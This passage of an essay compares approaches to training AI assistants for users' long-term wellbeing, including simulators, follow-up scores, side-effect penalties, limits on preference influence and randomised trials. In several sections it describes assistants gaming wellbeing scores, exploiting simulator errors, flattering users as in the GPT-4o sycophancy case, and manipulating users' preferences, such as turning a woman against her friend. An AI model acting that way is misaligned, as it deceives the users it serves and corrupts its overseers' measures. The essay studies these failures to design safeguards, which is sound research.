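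Liang and colleagues tested the effect of simulation errors by replacing the large world model with the assistant's own small one, which predicted outcomes less accurately. True utility fell only from +0.18 to +0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. Their explanation is that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

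That explanation is convincing about exaggeration, but it doesn't cover every kind of error. Suppose a simulator predicts the woman's score a month after each reply, and each prediction is typically off by 6 points in a random direction. It will rank the angry message (48) above the question (68) less than 1% of the time. It will rank the softer message (64) above the question about a third of the time, but over thousands of comparisons the question will still rank higher more often. Suppose instead that the simulator underestimates how long people stay hurt, and overrates every angry message by 25 points. It then predicts 73 for the angry message and ranks it first every time, and more training data only reinforces the mistake. So even if the assistant can't persuade the simulator to make a false prediction, it can learn to recommend whatever the simulator already overrates.

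In the shopping experiment, the simulator had to do little more than check a product against a requirement. In the quarrel, it would have to predict the friend's reaction, the woman's response, and so on for a month. Liang and colleagues concede that a simple query may not capture long chains of cause and effect. The method's value for personal advice depends on how accurately language models can simulate people.

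### Wellbeing in the companies' rules

Companies already ask for some concern with long-term wellbeing in the documents that describe how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which Anthropic uses directly in training its Claude models, asks Claude to consider what users request, the goals and standards behind the request, and their right to decide about their own lives. It also asks Claude to give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user". For example, if a user says their boss will fire them unless some code works, Claude should fix the code, but it might also notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

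Under the constitution, it is acceptable for people to rely on the model if they would still approve of doing so after thinking it over. A user who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude needn't teach them. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about their having other sources. Askell and Carlsmith want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not out of compulsion. They also rule out white lies, so Claude could not have told Susan Calvin that Ashe loved her, even if it made her happy.

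OpenAI's revised Model Spec of October 2026 includes care among its five values. According to Newsroom America, care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on. That describes a conscientious professional more than someone responsible for how a client's life goes. The Spec comes closer to the long-term view in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, where a user may realise that a harder choice "better serves their deeper commitments" and the model may help them think about this. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI removed an earlier section headed "love humanity" along with its style guidance, because he doesn't regard loving humanity as a matter of style.

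Both companies want the ordinary assistant to show some concern for the user's longer-term interests, whereas Anderson and colleagues would make those interests the objective of a separate mode. The companies' approach reaches people who would never turn on a coaching mode, but it is vaguer, because "appropriate weight" could mean a great deal or almost nothing. The rules also describe only intended behavior. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution. Even if the models followed either document perfectly, someone would still have to measure whether users fare better.

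### Is it paternalism?

An assistant that argues with a woman about her own friend, because of how it thinks her next month will go, looks a lot like the outsider Mill warned against. Anderson and colleagues take this objection seriously. They reply that she chooses the coaching mode, can see what it is for, gets a reason whenever the assistant disagrees, and can overrule it or switch it off. If she still wants the angry message after hearing the assistant's doubts, the assistant gives it to her.

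This is a good answer to the charge that the assistant overrides people. It also makes the long-term view much closer to the approval view than it first appears, because the woman makes the final decision under both. The two views differ mainly in what the developer rewards in training, and so in how hard and how well the assistant argues before she decides. The coach can improve her month only if it persuades her. Pushing harder may not help, since heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge.

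Anthropic can't appeal to the user's choice of mode in the same way, because its wellbeing passages apply to people who never asked for a coach. Askell and Carlsmith instead call for restraint, saying that Claude may voice a concern about something that is the user's to decide, but should then respect what the user wants. They also criticise excessive caution, unrequested moralising, and condescension about people's ability to make their own decisions.

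The reply is weaker against the charge of steering. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults, labels and interface design can influence users even when every choice is open, and they want auditors to examine these too. The label "coach", for example, sounds more admirable than "concierge". It is also unclear which of the woman's choices should count. Suppose she switched on the coach in January because she knows her temper, and in March she is furious and wants it off. Letting her turn it off respects her current decision but overrides the one she made when she was calm. Anderson and colleagues would let her, which is probably right for a commercial product, but it makes the coach easiest to turn off when she most needs it.

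### Whose idea of wellbeing?

Anderson and colleagues say their case for training on wellbeing doesn't depend on any single theory of wellbeing. The theories disagree about whether a comforting falsehood or a lost friendship is bad for someone, but the case requires only that immediate satisfaction is an incomplete guide to what is valuable, which nearly everyone accepts. For example, an athlete may find a training session painful and still be proud of it.

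That justifies looking beyond thumbs-up ratings, but it isn't enough to train a model. The outcomes they suggest include less regret, better relationships and more accurate beliefs, and these can conflict. Suppose the angry message ends the friendship. The woman is calmer and has no regrets, which the developer scores as +10, but she has lost a close relationship, which the developer scores as −20. If calm and regret get 70% of the weight and relationships get 30%, the message counts as slightly good for her (+1), but with equal weights it counts as bad (−5). Anderson and colleagues would let the weights vary with the context and the user's chosen role, which gives the user some control, but the developer still decides what weights each role implies.

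Askell and Carlsmith take a more practical approach, asking Claude to draw on what people have generally learned about being a good presence in someone's life. People tend to see flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, moralising as disrespectful, and honesty and support for someone's growth as signs of care. An assistant can use this folk wisdom to resolve many ordinary cases without a theory, but sensible people who share it would still give the woman different advice about whether to give up on her friend.

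A defender can also point out that developers can't avoid the question. A developer who trains on immediate approval gives all the weight to the woman's feelings tonight and none to how her next month goes, which few theories of wellbeing would support. Disagreement about wellbeing is therefore a reason to publish the weights and let users change them, but not much of a reason to keep the present ones.

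### Gaming the score

A follow-up score is still a proxy for long-term wellbeing, and where the two differ, training will teach the assistant to raise the score instead. An assistant could raise the average by encouraging only contented users to answer the questionnaire. It could also remind people of its good advice just before they answer.

An imperfect score can still be worth using. Suppose replies vary in their real effect on users with a standard deviation of 4 points, and vary independently by the same amount in how they change people's answers without changing their lives. If both effects follow a bell curve, a reply that raises the score by 10 points raises wellbeing by 5 on average. Half the gain is illusory, but the score is still far better than the ratings in the quarrel, which ranked the three replies backwards. Training may change these proportions, however. If it is easier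 for the assistant to change people's answers than to change their lives, the illusory share will grow, much as satisfaction in the shopping experiment rose to 0.97 while the shoppers lost out.

Anderson and colleagues propose training assistants on several targets, including truthfulness and the user's agency, and setting explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. A developer could also keep one measure, such as a second questionnaire, out of training and use it only to check results. OpenAI had no such check when it tested its GPT-4o update. It judged the model partly by the same thumbs-up ratings it had used in training.

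A second questionnaire would catch tricks that work on only one form, but it would not detect a change in the woman's preferences. After the friendship ends, the assistant could reduce her regret by helping her repair it or make new friends. It could also spend the month persuading her that the friend had never been worth having. If this induced preference change worked, she would sincerely report no regret on any questionnaire the developer gave her.

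## The view that an assistant's influence on the mind should be limited

People who want to limit an assistant's influence on the mind worry that it could talk the woman out of caring about her friend and then get credit for her contentment. They argue that nobody can yet predict well how a reply will change someone's feelings and wants, and that the assistant can change the wants people later use to judge it. A developer who rewards high ratings, or even high wellbeing scores, therefore rewards the assistant for making people want things that are easy to provide, as well as for meeting the wants they already have. On this view, the developer should not reward an assistant for changing minds at all.

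A model can learn to find such opportunities without anyone intending it. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on approval learned to identify the few users who would reward harmful advice. Ratings may not reveal influence either. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI advice, the AI changed people's behaviour, but the researchers detected no change in how people evaluated the AI. Participants whose advice drew on their personal context reported feeling more influenced, so a developer might have learned more by asking about influence directly.

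### Penalties for side effects in general

Researchers first tried to limit side effects in simulated robots, where the worry was broken vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe a general method for a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns which actions earn the most reward. At each step the agent receives

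total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state).

The baseline is the state of the world that the designer compares against, d is the distance from it, and β sets how much that distance matters. In relative reachability, d is the average reduction, across all possible states, in how easily the agent can reach them. If breaking a vase puts 40% of states out of reach and β is 10, the penalty is 4. A robot that would save 1 point by walking through the vase will therefore go around it, but a robot that earns 50 points for making an omelette will still break the eggs, even if the penalty is the same.

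If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including changes made by others. In one simulation, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo what it was rewarded for doing. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, since the vase would have broken if the agent had not acted. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step.

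*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures distance by what the agent could still achieve. Its method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes its ability to achieve them. The goals can be random, and as few as five prevented side effects in a small simulated world. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that stops people from switching it off becomes more able to achieve almost any goal. But the designer must choose the penalty's strength. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that the original method offers no principled way to do this and no guarantee about how often the agent will cause harm.

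The formula doesn't work well for a person's mood. If the baseline is the woman's mood when she asks for the angry message, her natural recovery from 44 to 60 counts as a deviation, and an agent that could prevent it would have a reason to, as with the sushi. If the baseline is how she would have felt without the assistant, an assistant that cheers her up is penalized until she feels worse again, which gives it a reason to bring her mood back down. Comparing step by step removes these incentives, but the distance is still a poor measure of harm. A cruel reply that ruins her week may put no mood permanently out of reach, because bad moods pass. Yet even a harmless reply usually leaves a lasting memory, so she can't return to never having read it.

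Attainable utility has a different gap, because it measures the agent's abilities, not hers. Her misery counts only if it affects the agent's ability to achieve its goals, and the agent can incur as large a penalty for comforting her as for upsetting her. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value and learning those weights from human feedback. That would help, but it requires a judgement about what is good for her, which a general penalty was meant to avoid.

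### Counting other people's welfare

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, make the welfare of others part of the agent's objective. While the agent is working, it receives α₁ × its own reward. At the step where it finishes, leaving the world in state s′, it receives

α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′).

Each V is one possible account of how well things will go for others from that state onwards, and P(V) is the probability that it is correct. The caring coefficients, α₁ and α₂, set how much the agent's own reward and other people's futures count, and γ discounts the future. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot chef in a shared student kitchen, which should clean up and should not finish the milk if someone else may need it.

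The researchers tested the idea in a gridworld, a simulated board of squares. Two agents each had to build a box in a factory, which only one key could open. In the version where both acted at once, the first agent received its own reward plus α₂ times the second agent's reward.

| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | Its own reward | The other's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
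| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Waits for the other to finish with the key | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key but saves the other agent 90, so it returns the key once α₂ exceeds 1/90. When α₂ is above 1, it gives up 8 points to save the other agent 8, for no net gain. More concern can also hurt third parties. In another gridworld, an agent that cared a little about a gardener walked around her flowers, while one that cared ten times as much built an expensive fence, which forced someone else to take a longer route.

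The agent in these experiments had accurate information about what others wanted, but an assistant would not. Suppose an assistant estimates that writing the angry message has an effect of −12 if the friendship is good for the woman and +15 if the friend is exploiting her. If it puts the chance of a good friendship at 80%, the expected effect is −6.6 and it doesn't write the message. At 40%, the expected effect is +4.2 and it does. The decision depends entirely on a guess about the friendship based on a few typed lines. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that wrong estimates could lead designers to believe an agent was improving people's wellbeing when it wasn't.

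They also propose a more cautious version, which penalises the agent for making others worse off than they were at the start but gives no credit for making them better off. This version would not help in the quarrel, because the woman starts at 44 and all three replies leave her above that a month later. The angry message would incur no penalty even though it slows her recovery.

Being considerate therefore doesn't really limit influence, because it rewards an agent for improving people's lives, including by changing their minds. It also takes people's values as given, so if the assistant can change those values, it needs a rule for which ones count.

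### When the assistant can change the judge

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a woman called Alice who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. If developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her health worries worked better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but her earlier self would have been horrified by the result.

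Standard models of reinforcement learning use one fixed reward function, which scores how good each action is. In the model that Carroll and colleagues propose, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same action can therefore earn different rewards depending on the cognitive state in which the person judges it. Each action can also change both the world and θ.

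In an invented example, on each of two nights the assistant can either tell the woman that her friend was never worth having or leave the subject alone. Disparaging the friend on the first night persuades her, and she stays persuaded. Leaving the subject alone is worth 0 to her whether or not she has been persuaded. Before she is persuaded, she would value each disparaging conversation at −10, and afterwards she would value it at +20.

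| | Judged by her earlier self | Judged by her later self |
|---|---|---|
| First night's disparagement | −10 | +20 |
| Second night's disparagement | −10 | +20 |
| Total | −20 | +40 |

Her two selves disagree about whether the same two conversations did her good. Scoring each night by how she feels at the time gives a total of −10 + 20 = +10, so an assistant trained on that total would turn her against her friend.

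A longer horizon can make such influence more attractive. Suppose that persuading her is much more unpleasant and loses 100 points on the first night instead of 10. Over two nights, persuading her lowers the assistant's total, but each later night adds 20 points, so the assistant comes out ahead from the seventh night onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for people who can permanently switch between two reward functions. If the new one yields a higher average reward in the long run, the best strategy over a long enough horizon is always to change the person. This is a serious problem for training on long-term wellbeing scores. Shortening the horizon isn't a general solution, because some bad influence raises the score immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today but loses the user's trust later, and that loss affects the score only over a longer horizon.

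Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which version of a person an AI should serve. The third column shows how each applies to the original two-night example.

| Notion of alignment | Whose judgement counts | What the assistant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her self at each moment | Disparages the friend | Pays for making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Her self at the end | Disparages the friend | Ignores every earlier self |
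| Initial reward | Her self at the start | Leaves it alone | Can lock in wants she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have had without the AI | Leaves it alone | Gives up on improving her wants, and may still permit bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her self at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of her wants unchanged | Leaves it alone | Often permits almost nothing |
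| Myopic reward | Her self now, for the next step only | Leaves it alone | Permits clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers correct | Depends on the self chosen | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self | Leaves it alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

ParetoUD, short for Pareto unambiguous desirability, requires every possible self to judge the AI's behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. Among the strategies that pass, it selects one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. RLHF resembles the final-reward approach, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

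The initial-reward rule can fail as a safeguard, even though changing someone's wants can't change the standard by which their original self judges the AI. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he doesn't act on it. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into the life of a poet, which he will then hate. The assistant has no incentive to change his wants as an end in itself, but changing them is the best way to satisfy his original ones.

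Carroll and colleagues find that all eight notions either permit influence people may not want or are too cautious to be much use. Their examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each notion can fail but not how often it would. They also assume complete knowledge of people's reward functions and how these change. As they point out, this makes the result more worrying, because even perfect information about the woman's two selves would not determine which one the assistant should serve.

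### Removing the incentive to act through the mind

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose that designers stop rewarding effects that pass through "delicate" parts of the world, meaning parts that deliberate action can easily damage and whose ideal state is hard to specify. Their example is a person's political beliefs. A designer should not try to specify the right beliefs for a user, but can train an agent so that changing them earns it no reward.

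Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, whom the agent can push into a river. An ordinary agent does this and earns 10 points. Their method calculates rewards as if the person were still on the path, whatever the agent has done. Pushing the person then gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it can still respond to changes in the delicate part of the world, though it has no reason to cause them.

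For an assistant, the developer would score the outcome by what the woman would have wanted without the assistant's influence. In the two-night example, the conversations would score −20 instead of +10, so training would discourage them. The developer could estimate those wants by simulating a trusted assistant in its place, using a rule for how such wants usually develop, or assuming they stay as they were at the start. A simulation or an assumption is necessary because, once effects unfold over more than one step, experiments alone generally can't separate the part that passes through her wants from the rest.

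This method removes an incentive for influence but does not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues say it is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do much harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They tested the method on a simulated recommender system, a program that chooses which articles to show, with users who became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive slowed the change in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the articles were chosen at random.

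People are probably stable in some respects and not in others. A stray remark won't usually change how someone votes. But the woman is angry, is asking for advice and may talk to the assistant every night. Even with no incentive to change her view of her friend, the assistant could do so just by taking her side of the story at face value.

### Penalties and budgets for changing wants

A developer who can't rely on stability could penalise the change itself. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) do this by first training a model to predict how tastes change, using records of what users saw and chose. They then simulate how the same users' tastes would change under a new recommender. Finally, they compare the results with two "safe" reference points: users' initial tastes, and the tastes they would develop if the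 recommender showed items at random. The second roughly approximates having no recommender, and accounts for tastes changing anyway.

In a test on simulated users, the penalised system earned reward for items that appealed to users as they had become and for items that would have appealed to the two reference versions of them.

| Average appeal of the chosen items to | Trained for long-run engagement | Trained with the penalties |
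|---|---|---|
| Users as they became | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users as they were at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Users as they would have become with random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised system had changed users so much that what they now chose would have been worth nothing to them by their original preferences. The penalised system avoided this but got about 30% less engagement. It was bound to do better on the last two rows, since it was trained on them. With real people, a developer would have only a learned model of users, so it is more informative that a system trained on such a model did almost as well as one trained directly on the simulated users. However, the researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and real people's wants are likely to change in more complicated ways.

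Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a budget for influence. They argue that preventing all influence on people's preferences is implausible, because people partly form their preferences through the tools they use. Their rule requires that

Σ distance(wants with the assistant, wants under the baseline) ≤ B,

where the sum runs over time and B is the budget. A second limit caps the distance at any one moment. The baseline need not be silence. For a teaching assistant, it could be what a student would come to want with a human tutor.

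Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure the distance and how large B should be. The sum also has the odd consequence that a modest lesson someone remembers can use more of the budget than a day of being badly misled. A change of 1 point that lasts 30 days uses 30 points, while a change of 10 points that lasts one day uses 10. The distance is also the same whether the change is good or bad, so Kanwal and Tran add other conditions, such as not increasing factual errors on which someone's preferences depend, and limiting how much the person would later regret the result. These additions are sensible, but they require a judgement about which changes are good, as the long-term wellbeing view does.

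### Help that works by changing minds

The main objection to limiting influence is that much of the help people want is a form of influence. Comforting someone changes how they feel, teaching changes what they believe, and good advice often changes what they want to do. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) observes that people, as social animals, rely on each other's influence, and it distinguishes benign influence from malign. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) cites research in which well-designed AI systems encouraged critical thinking, strengthened long-term planning and delivered clinically validated mental health treatment.

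It is hard to exclude bad influence without also excluding good influence, as the two-night example shows when its numbers are applied to a different story. A depressed man believes that nothing will help, and he rates each attempt to persuade him to see a doctor at −10. Once persuaded and treated, he rates each attempt at +20. Most people would want the assistant to persuade him, yet the rules that protected the woman from being turned against her friend would stop it from doing so. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where a new story can make the influence seem desirable without any change to the mathematics. The cases differ in whether the new attitude is better founded than the old one, and the reward numbers don't include that.

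Doing nothing also has effects. If the woman would otherwise write something far worse at midnight, an assistant that stays out of it allows a harm it could have reduced. She may also take a refusal to help as disapproval. Krakovna and colleagues recognised a similar difficulty with robots. A robot driving along a winding road will crash if it stops acting at any moment, so a penalty that compares its actions with doing nothing would overlook coffee spilled in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too. Kanwal and Tran add that leaving people's preferences to develop undisturbed is a poor standard when addiction or discrimination is already shaping them.

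Defenders can reply that most of them don't propose a ban on influence. Under path-specific objectives, an assistant may comfort someone as a side effect of answering honestly and kindly, so long as training doesn't reward it for changing what the person wants. This reply is convincing for most everyday advice, but less so for tutoring or therapy, where the purpose is to change the person and a developer who ignores that change has little left to reward.

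They can also limit which changes count as delicate. A developer could reward a tutor for teaching facts, which outsiders can check, but not for changing a student's loyalties or ambitions. That would allow a great deal of useful teaching, but learning facts can also change what students want. Kanwal and Tran report from their earlier research that correcting students' mistaken beliefs about learning changed what kind of education they wanted. Most people would call that influence legitimate, so a rule against influencing wants would need an exception for it.

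Another reply is that people can ask for influence. If the woman wants help to calm down, and both her angry self and her calm self think the help is worth having, even ParetoUD permits it. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to influence users, some because they wanted to make their own decisions and others because they worried about bias. Neither objection applies strongly to help that someone requested for their own purpose. But consent doesn't cover useful advice that a person would rather not hear. In the quarrel, the most helpful reply was the question about what the message was for, which the woman disliked. If her angry self would have preferred no reply at all, ParetoUD rules out the question.

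Kanwal and Tran suggest that the limits should grow with the system's influence. A companion that remembers months of conversations needs far more limits than a program that answers one question about a recipe. This seems right, since an assistant that gives slanted advice could affect millions of people, while a friend who does so affects only a few.

The view starts from the claim that nobody can predict effects on minds well, but most of its methods require predicting what someone would have come to want without the assistant, which is half of the forecast that was supposed to be too hard. Using the woman's wants as they were at the start avoids this prediction, though the developer still has to find out what they were. This does little harm over one evening, but over several years it would mean judging the assistant by wants she may have outgrown for unrelated reasons.

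## The view that assistants should be tested and monitored like treatments

Developers can measure how a reply affected someone even if nobody can reliably predict the effect. People who hold this view would test an assistant like a new medicine, by giving it to some people, comparing them with others who go without it, and continuing to monitor users after release. They don't need to decide in advance whether developers should train for approval, long-term wellbeing or restraint, because a trial can compare all three.

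A randomised trial gets round the difficulty that nobody can observe the same woman both with and without the angry message. Since chance decides who gets the assistant, the two groups differ at the start only by luck, and the average of those who go without it stands in for how the others would have fared:

average effect = average score with the assistant − average score without it.

A positive average effect can hide losses for many people. An average of +4 points could mean that everyone gained 4, or that 60% of people gained 12 and the other 40% lost 8.

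The argument for testing and monitoring assistants is mostly historical. Kind and competent people have run programmes that they and their clients believed in, but researchers later found that the programmes had no benefit or did some harm.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, thought that boys heading for trouble would do better if an adult outside the family gave them steady friendship and guidance. In the late 1930s, his staff matched boys from two working-class cities in Massachusetts into 325 pairs and randomly chose one boy in each pair to get help. From 1939 to 1945, counsellors visited the treated boys about twice a month, tutored them, arranged medical care, advised their parents and sent almost half the boys to summer camp. The other boys got no special services. The staff cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942 because of wartime shortages.

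Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. McCord (1978), in *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects*, then traced the men in middle age. Many remembered their counsellors with great affection, and two-thirds of the treated men who returned a questionnaire said the programme had helped them. In Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, McCord's research assistant recalls men saying, unprompted, that they would have gone to prison without it.

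Their comparison group told McCord otherwise. Gottfredson (2010), in *Deviancy training*, gives the main figures:

| | Treated men | Comparison men |
|---|---|---|
| Had died by the follow-up | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| At least two crimes, among men with a criminal record | 78% | 67% |
| White-collar or professional job, among men who answered | 29% | 43% |

Equal numbers of men in each group had been convicted of a crime. But the treated men who had died were about six years younger at death on average, and the treated men still alive reported more alcoholism and stress-related illness. McCord was so surprised that she redid the analysis from scratch.

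She suggested several explanations. The boys might have come to depend on help that then stopped, or to see themselves as people who needed it. Spending time with adults who held different values might have caused inner conflicts that later made them ill, or the programme might have left them expecting more from life than they later got. She tested these ideas as far as her data allowed and found some support only for the last, because treated men were more often dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages. She and other researchers later proposed "deviancy training", in which boys at summer camp rewarded each other for bragging about breaking rules. Boys who went to camp more than once did much worse than their matched partners. However, staff chose the campers after the coin toss, and may have chosen boys who were already in difficulty.

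How much harm the programme did is open to dispute. Gottfredson reports that when the staff reduced the size of the study, they dropped about 60 pairs because the treated boy had few needs, without applying the same test to his partner. This removed the best-adjusted boys from the treated group but a more mixed set from the comparison group. Afterwards the comparison boys had a slight advantage on 19 of 20 background measures. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) also lists 31% of the treated boys as having an absent father, against 23% of the others. Welsh and colleagues followed the men into old age and found no clear difference in deaths. The treated men's risk of death was 1.05 times that of the others (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.11).

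The evidence of harm is therefore weaker than popular accounts suggest, and much weaker than the evidence that gratitude is a poor guide to whether help worked. More than five years of devoted help produced no detectable benefit, yet most of the men who gave an opinion were sure it had done them good.

### Debriefing after trauma

Psychological debriefing is a session held soon after a traumatic event, in which a helper encourages people to go over what happened and assures them that their reactions are normal. It spread quickly in the 1980s and 1990s, when few people had tested it.

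Cochrane's *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* reviews 15 randomised trials of single debriefing sessions held within a month of a traumatic event. People who had a session had slightly worse PTSD symptoms than those who did not, with standardised effects (d) of 0.11 at one to four months and 0.26 at six to thirteen months. Each d is the difference between the two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. One trial found that debriefing multiplied the odds of PTSD at one year by 2.51 (confidence interval 1.24 to 5.09). If 10% of people would have had PTSD without a session, about 22% would have it with one, with a confidence interval from 12% to 36%.

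Psychologists have suggested that going over the event so early may strengthen the memory or interrupt a recovery that most people make without help. That recovery also helps explain why debriefing seemed to work, since most people felt better some months after their session, just as the woman in the quarrel scores higher a month later whatever the assistant does.

Cochrane's recommendation that compulsory debriefing "should cease" didn't require proof of harm, because there was no good evidence of benefit to set against the risk. It therefore doesn't depend on the most alarming number, which comes from only one trial. Most of the trials were of poor quality, and defenders of debriefing can point out that these trials gave it to individuals, whereas it began as a group session for emergency crews.

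### Lessons for whole schools

More recent programmes have tried to protect teenagers' mental health by teaching coping skills to everyone in a class. In MYRIAD, a British trial of mindfulness training, researchers randomised whole schools, because classmates influence each other. The trial included 85 schools and 8,376 pupils aged 11 to 14 (*Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials*). The main outcomes were risk of depression, social and emotional functioning, and wellbeing. Kuyken, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training*, found that a year later, pupils who had the training did no better on any of these than pupils who had their school's usual lessons. One explanation is that most pupils hardly practised at home. If so, mindfulness might still help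 people who practise it, but that is a weak reason to teach it to whole classes.

WISE Teens, a programme in Sydney, taught pupils skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, which trains people to tolerate distress and manage strong emotions. According to MDedge, 598 pupils aged about 13 had eight weekly lessons of about 50 minutes, and 566 had their normal classes. Immediately afterwards, the pupils who took the lessons reported more depression and anxiety than those who didn't. Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, quotes an article saying that most of the harms faded within months, but these pupils still had poorer relationships with their parents after six months. Perhaps the lessons led some teenagers to dwell on feelings that would otherwise have passed.

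This study was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The *WISE Teens* page of the Prevention Services Clearinghouse, a US government service that grades such research, gives it the lowest rating. On its own, the study would be weak evidence of harm, but National Elf Service's *AWARE and INSPIRE* also reports mixed results and unexpected harms from other school trials in the UK.

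Advocates of testing naturally cite past cases in which help failed. These cases show that the people giving and receiving help may not notice when it fails, but they can't show how often help fails.

### What a developer would have to do

In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman advises developers to look for unintended consequences because they "are almost always present". Alison Darcy, who founded the company behind the therapy chatbot Woebot, wants a formal comparison of risks and benefits, followed by ongoing monitoring. In practice, a developer who follows this view would need to do six things.

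The developer names an outcome before the trial starts so that it can't pick a flattering one afterwards. It should measure others too, because the same help can improve one outcome and worsen another. Gottfredson describes a school programme in South Carolina that randomly assigned some struggling pupils to counselling and tutoring. Among final-year pupils, 76% of those assigned graduated, compared with 42% of the others. But the assigned pupils also reported more drug use.

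Testing an assistant like a treatment requires a comparison group and a follow-up long enough for later effects to appear. It also requires comparing how many people got worse in each group, since some of those who used the assistant would have got worse anyway. The comparison still can't identify which individuals the assistant harmed.

The next step is a staged release, in which a small share of users get the new version before everyone else. The last is a stopping rule, set in advance, that specifies what result will halt the release. Without one, a worried developer may react to noise, or a hopeful one may explain away a real decline. Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. When there is no real difference between versions, a developer who checks once at the usual 5% threshold will still find one 5% of the time. Checking five times as the data come in raises that rate to about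 14%. Using a threshold of about 1.6% at each check brings it back to 5%.

Suppose 20,000 users get a new version, 20,000 keep the old one, and wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The developer checks the results five times, adding another fifth of the users' answers each time. Under this rule, it would withdraw the new version if that version's users averaged at least 1.1 points lower than the others at the first check, or at least 0.5 points lower at the last. It could also stop sooner for harm than for benefit, which seems reasonable when the old version is still available.

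OpenAI already does some of this testing and monitoring. It tried its GPT-4o update on a small share of users first, and withdrew it once the sycophancy became clear. But its account doesn't mention a wellbeing measure, a follow-up of people who had used the flattering version, a count of those who fared worse, or a threshold set in advance for withdrawing the update. OpenAI could add most of these to the user trials it already runs.

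### Trials of chatbots built for wellbeing

Researchers have started to run such trials on chatbots designed to improve mental health. One of the first, in 2025, tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) reports that Therabot reduced symptoms of depression by 39% over four weeks. That figure would include any recovery people made without help, so the trial compared Therabot's users with people on a waiting list.

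Two trials published in 2026 show what such comparisons can and can't establish. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot talks with students about their mood and suggests activities such as journaling or complimenting someone. Menzel and colleagues tested overit, a chatbot that spends about 20 minutes helping someone find and question a painful belief about a break-up.

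| | Flourish | overit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 486 students at three US colleges | 254 adults in the US and UK |
| Compared with | Waiting list | Surveys only |
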